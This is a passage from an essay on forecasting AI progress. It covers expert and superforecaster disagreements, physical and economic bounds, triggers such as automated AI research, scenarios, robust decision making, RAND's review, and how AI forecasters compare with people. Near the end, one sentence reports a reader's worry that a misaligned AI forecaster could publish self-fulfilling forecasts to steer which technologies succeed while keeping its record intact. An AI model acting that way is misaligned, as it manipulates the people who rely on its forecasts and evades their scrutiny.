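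The groups stayed far apart on how AI would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was over 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' figures but didn't close the gap, partly because the groups interpreted the assumption differently. Experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on that and pointed to physical barriers and human intervention.

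With eight experts, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so it can shift noticeably if one person changes their answer. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. METR calls the results suggestive, which seems right.

Conditional forecasts also don't show whether abundant compute would cause faster progress. If compute grew 25-fold a year, the most likely reason would be that AI was already earning enormous sums. A forecaster would therefore expect faster progress in that world even if the extra chips contributed nothing. A government that wants to know what buying chips would achieve needs a forecast of cause and effect. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) points out that nobody can word a prediction market's rules to capture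 this. A forecaster can be asked the causal question directly, but nobody can reliably score the answer. It is also impossible to score a conditional forecast whose condition never happens, as with literally unlimited compute.

### Bounds from physics and economics

Forecasters can set bounds on AI's growth without a theory of how AI will develop. For example, the sunlight that reaches the Earth limits how many times AI's power use can double, regardless of who designs the chips.

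Bounds could also narrow the disagreement about energy in METR's pilot. The world uses energy at an average rate of roughly 20 terawatts. Factories make very roughly a terawatt of solar panels a year, which yield less than 0.2 terawatts averaged over day and night. Doubling the world's energy supply with solar alone would therefore take more than a hundred years of production at this rate. AI systems and robots might first build far more factories, so this doesn't prove the superforecasters right. But building the factories would take time, and people would see it happening.

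Economic bounds are softer. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stopped further growth. It assumes that better algorithms would add a factor of 1,000, for a ten-million-fold increase in effective compute. Spread over a decade, that is fivefold growth a year, compared with at least tenfold until then. The estimate depends on how much power and how many chips the world can produce, and an intelligence explosion might change both.

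The firmest bounds tend to be the least useful. Landauer's limit, for instance, is so far from what current hardware achieves that it rules out almost nothing anyone expects this decade.

### Leading indicators and triggers

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the event people care about. A trigger is a value of the indicator at which people have agreed in advance to act or rethink their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise any plan that assumes AGI is far off.

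The second trigger may be close. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in the six months to August 2026. If the share kept rising by the same number of points, it would pass half around February 2027. If instead the ratio of Claude-led research to the rest kept multiplying at the same rate, as on an S-shaped curve, the share would have passed half by October 2026. Even then, people could dispute whether the trigger had been met, since leading research under human supervision may not count as automating it.

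An indicator used to trigger a response has to leave enough time for that response. Such triggers are least reliable when progress accelerates, which is when people most need them. Suppose a government needs 18 months to set up an inspection agency and wants it running before AI agents have a time horizon of 32 working weeks. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles five times in 18 months, so the government must start when the horizon is one week, about where it is now. If the doubling time then fell to 1.8 months, the agency would open nine months late.

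Public tests are poor indicators of how much AI speeds up AI research. One of them, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, after which the test could no longer measure progress. The company argues that outsiders need evidence from inside AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one internal measure, which is how often Claude matches a human researcher's judgement about the next step at a difficult point in a project. That rate rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

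Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would most like companies to publish: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing internally, how research spending divides between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The last figure would help distinguish how much research work AI does from how much progress results. Sarma and colleagues note that a company might automate more and more of its research yet advance no faster than before, because ideas are getting harder to find.

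An indicator can also show a change without showing what comes next. Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated since 2023, but could not determine a growth rate.

Sarma and colleagues advise setting clear triggers, but they are also wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these events. Attaching only a small, reversible step to each trigger, such as a formal review within a month, could reconcile their advice with their concern.

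### Scenarios and wargames

A scenario is a detailed story of how events might unfold. In a wargame, people play the governments, companies or armies in such a story and choose their moves. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the AI 2027 scenario by comparing it to wargames about an invasion of Taiwan. The designers of those wargames can't predict the course of a war precisely, but the exercise leaves people better prepared and less surprised.

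The scenario needed this kind of defence because the model behind its dates had errors. That model, described in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, combined METR's time horizons with the forecasters' own estimates of what they could not measure. After two critics examined it, corrections and improvements moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The change matters to someone deciding whether to start a five-year training programme, but a reader who wants to know which decisions would fall to a president and which to a company's chief executive can learn about as much from the story with either date.

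Adding details to a scenario makes it more vivid and often more believable to readers, but it also makes the scenario less likely. If a scenario contains twenty independent details, each 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them happen is about 12 percent.

Wargames also have trouble with superhuman AI. A diplomat can play a foreign minister, but nobody can play a mind that finds moves no person would think of. The editor John Campbell raised this objection to Vinge's story. Designers could have a current AI system play the part, but it would be weaker than the system the game is about. A wargame about takeoff is therefore better at testing how people would react than at showing what the AI would do.

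### Robust decision making

Under deep uncertainty, planners can ask which policy does tolerably in many futures instead of which future is likeliest. Researchers at RAND developed this into a method called robust decision making. In a real study, a computer may run each policy through thousands of futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. Three of each are enough to show the principle. The scores here are invented, with 100 the best:

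| Policy | AI progress slows | Rapid growth continues | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Build expertise and monitoring | 85 | 70 | 60 |
| Impose emergency limits now | 40 | 75 | 80 |

If a slowdown is the most likely future, a planner who prepares only for that will wait and see. To find a robust policy, the planner can calculate each policy's regret, which is how many points worse it scores than the best policy for the future that occurs. The largest possible regret is 80 points for waiting (if there is an explosion), 60 for emergency limits (if progress slows) and 20 for building expertise. Building expertise is therefore the robust choice, although it isn't the best policy in any of the three futures.

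In the same calculation, if the two faster futures are equally likely, building expertise has the highest average score whenever the chance of a slowdown is between about 22 and 73 percent. People whose estimates differ widely within that range could still agree on what to do.

The answer is only as good as the scores and the list of futures. If the planner left out a future in which AI companies gained control of the monitoring agency, building expertise would look safer than it was. An extreme enough future can also dominate the calculation. If waiting scored minus 10,000 in the event of an explosion, almost any precaution would look justified. Sarma and colleagues warn about this and about hidden costs, such as research that a badly designed rule prevents. They recommend spending first on things that help in most futures, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI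 systems, and forums for international coordination.

### RAND's review of the field

Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the review by Sarma and colleagues. The researchers supplied outlines, then checked and revised the drafts, which contained outdated facts and citations of papers that did not exist. They verified every reference but did not search the literature systematically, so the review is a better guide to the main arguments than to how much evidence supports each one.

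Several of their criticisms concern the measurements that forecasters rely on. When researchers hid one answer option in MMLU exam questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57 percent of the time, which suggests that the exam may have been in its training data. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day the company announced a new model's score.

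Small teams build the forecasting models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. Climate scientists do this with one another's models. Sarma and colleagues also take seriously the objection that AGI is not a single threshold. A system that beats people in 80 percent of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields remain.

They make eight recommendations, here in shortened form:

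1. Use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than to find one date to plan around.
2. Build the capacity to adapt, with clear triggers for reassessment.
3. Ask conditional questions that bear on real choices.
4. Fund a wider range of methods, and bring in economists, historians and others.
5. Have independent teams try to break the influential models.
6. Pay for continuous testing of AI systems by organisations outside the companies that build them.
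7. Follow several indicators in real time, since yearly assessments would be too slow.
8. Have AI companies track how much of their research AI is doing.

The third addresses a common reason officials ignore forecasts. A minister can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some disaster whether a particular policy would lower it to 10 percent or raise it to 30.

Sarma and colleagues also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but legislators would have to set up the retraining programmes and unemployment insurance years earlier. The need to prepare early is a problem for all the proposals. The review concedes that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, most of the research it proposes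 would come too late to matter.

### Preparing without knowing the details

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of Forethought, argue that people can prepare for an intelligence explosion without knowing what it would produce. They estimate that chips for running AI systems increase 2.5-fold a year and efficiency tenfold, so the amount of research the systems can do grows about 25-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If AI and human research effort were equal one year and these trends continued, their total would be about 13 times as large a year later. They conclude that AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, though progress would be slower wherever research needs long or expensive experiments.

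To show what much faster progress would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The first moon landing comes in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Because people would not think ten times as fast, they also suggest imagining that technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

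This supports a forecast that, whatever the new technologies are, governments will have less time to decide about each of them, so it makes sense to settle some questions beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, making the people who control advanced AI more accountable, and building AI tools that help groups negotiate and make decisions. They also suggest removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI, starting to design laws for new questions such as who owns resources in space, and helping more people understand what an intelligence explosion would involve.

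MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving all this to much more capable AI systems that could do it better later, because some dangers will arrive before such systems do and some solutions are possible only in advance. For example, rivals have more reason to sign an agreement to share power while none of them knows who will win.

Even these preparations depend to some extent on which resources are scarce. Spreading data centres among many countries limits any one government's power only while compute is scarce. If compute were abundant everywhere, whoever had the best algorithms or the most robots might have the advantage, and where the data centres were would matter much less. Accountability and faster decisions depend less on which resource is scarce.

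### Can AI systems forecast better than people?

AI systems may also help with forecasting. An AI forecaster is usually a language model with software that makes it search for news, divide a question into parts and combine several answers. In July 2025, Lu (*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models scored better than the crowd but significantly worse than superforecasters, the best human forecasters. Four months later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

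ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions cover series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts, where looking up past values helps a great deal. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, such as an election. Early in 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, which is a small gap. A calibrated forecaster who is always 88.5 percent sure of her answer scores 0.102, the same as one leading model, and one who is always 90.6 percent sure scores 0.085, which is 0.017 lower.

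The Forecasting Research Institute had estimated that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they probably already had. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and a system from Cassi AI had since become the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. Overall, the institute could not distinguish the accuracy of Cassi's system from that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41), nor could it for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). These p-values mean that the data don't rule out equal skill, but they don't show that the skill is equal.

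The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on entirely different questions, and the institute adjusted statistically for the difference in difficulty. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this comparison in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* and asks for a contest in which both sides have the same questions, start time and information. He has a commercial interest in the answer, but his objection is sound, and the institute itself warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

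Another problem with the market questions is that the AI systems can see the market's price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, examined 527 human and machine forecasters on ForecastBench. Of those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no extra skill would pass a 5 percent test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. So a high score on these questions may mainly reflect how well a system chooses when to copy the price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives an example of why copying is risky. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, market prices swung towards no further rise in American interest rates, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts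 and were right.

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten of its professional forecasters compete against a team made up of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means equally good:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
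| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals still won in the summer, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of them individually beat every bot. Hatch would add that Metaculus's professionals are not the superforecasters his company certifies. But the best people and the best AI systems now perform too similarly to rank on questions of this kind.

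That does not yet show that AI systems can forecast further ahead. Nearly all of these questions resolve within months, and superforecasters have done badly at predicting AI's own future, so matching them may mean little on that subject. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. They gave 7 and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. One system explained that halving colds "without transformative AI acceleration" would be extraordinarily hard, but it did not address whether such an acceleration will happen, which is the main uncertainty about 2040. Agreement between the two systems is also weak evidence if they use similar language models and read the same websites.

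The clearer advantage of AI forecasters is that they are faster and cheaper than people. The answer about colds took five minutes and cost $8. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, though a year earlier he had argued that such systems couldn't compete with the best people. He thinks a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know what would make the event more or less likely. An AI forecaster could answer hundreds of conditional questions about a policy, which would be far too expensive with a panel of people.

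### How much room for improvement is left?

If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, more capable AI systems will not do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be true of events such as elections. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, makes a similar case. The study found that markets on American football and film revenues were only 3 to 6 percent more accurate than simple statistical formulas, so most of the remaining error may be unavoidable.

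Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately make their games hard to predict by using salary caps and drafts to keep the teams even. On the football data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than that of guessing 50 percent every time. On Metaculus, where most questions concern world affairs, the professionals beat that guess by 0.13.

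He then tries to estimate the ceiling. Imagine a market that puts an event at 50 percent, and the event is going to happen. The best possible AI system would on average give it the following probability:

| If the best AI improves on top forecasters as much as | Its forecast |
|---|---|
| prediction markets improved on simple formulas | 54% |
| an elite team improved on ordinary superforecasters | 56% |
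| chess programs improved on human champions | 62% |

Alexander admits that his calculations are rough and that he relied on AI for some of them. The analogies are also loose, since an election forecaster can't practise millions of times, as a chess program can by playing itself. He gives about a 70 percent chance that AI systems will do much better than the best people, and estimates that we should know within two years.

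The ceiling on forecasting accuracy probably differs between questions. Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may, unlike a football game, involve almost no unavoidable uncertainty, because a sufficiently brilliant mind could work out whether AGI is within easy reach. This seems too optimistic. A mind that understood AI well enough to know that would have much of the knowledge needed to build AGI, so Popper's argument applies. To forecast job losses, it would also have to predict laws and elections, and chaos limits machines' predictions as well as people's.

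### Forecasts that change what people do

Better forecasters create another problem, because people act on their predictions. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies adopted it as a shared timetable, and each feared falling behind if it missed the target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI may also help make themselves come true by attracting money and researchers.

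Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose an outbreak has a 60 percent chance of becoming an epidemic if the government does nothing, and a 10 percent chance if it acts. The government acts whenever the official forecast is 50 percent or higher. If the forecaster announces 60 percent, the government acts and the true chance is 10 percent. If she announces 10 percent, the government does nothing and the true chance is 60 percent. No number she could publish would be right, however much compute she had.

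The difficulty arises because the government responds suddenly at 50 percent. If it responded in proportion to the forecast, so that the chance of an epidemic was 60 percent minus half the published forecast, a forecast of 40 percent would be correct. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argues more generally that an accurate forecast exists as long as changing the forecast doesn't change the outcome by more than the same amount.

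In other cases several forecasts would be accurate. Suppose investors fund a technology only if its published chance of success is at least 50 percent, and it has a 70 percent chance with their money and a 20 percent chance without it. Forecasts of 70 percent and 20 percent would each be accurate if published. A forecaster who always published the higher number would be as well calibrated as one who always published the lower, so calibration can't be used to choose between them. If millions of people came to trust the same AI forecaster, whoever controlled it could influence which technologies succeeded without hurting its record. Another reader worried that a misaligned AI system might do this for its own purposes.

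Conditional forecasts avoid much of this trouble. A forecast of "60 percent if the government does nothing, 10 percent if it acts" remains correct whatever the government decides. Investors who saw both estimates, 70 and 20 percent, would likewise know that the outcome depended largely on them.
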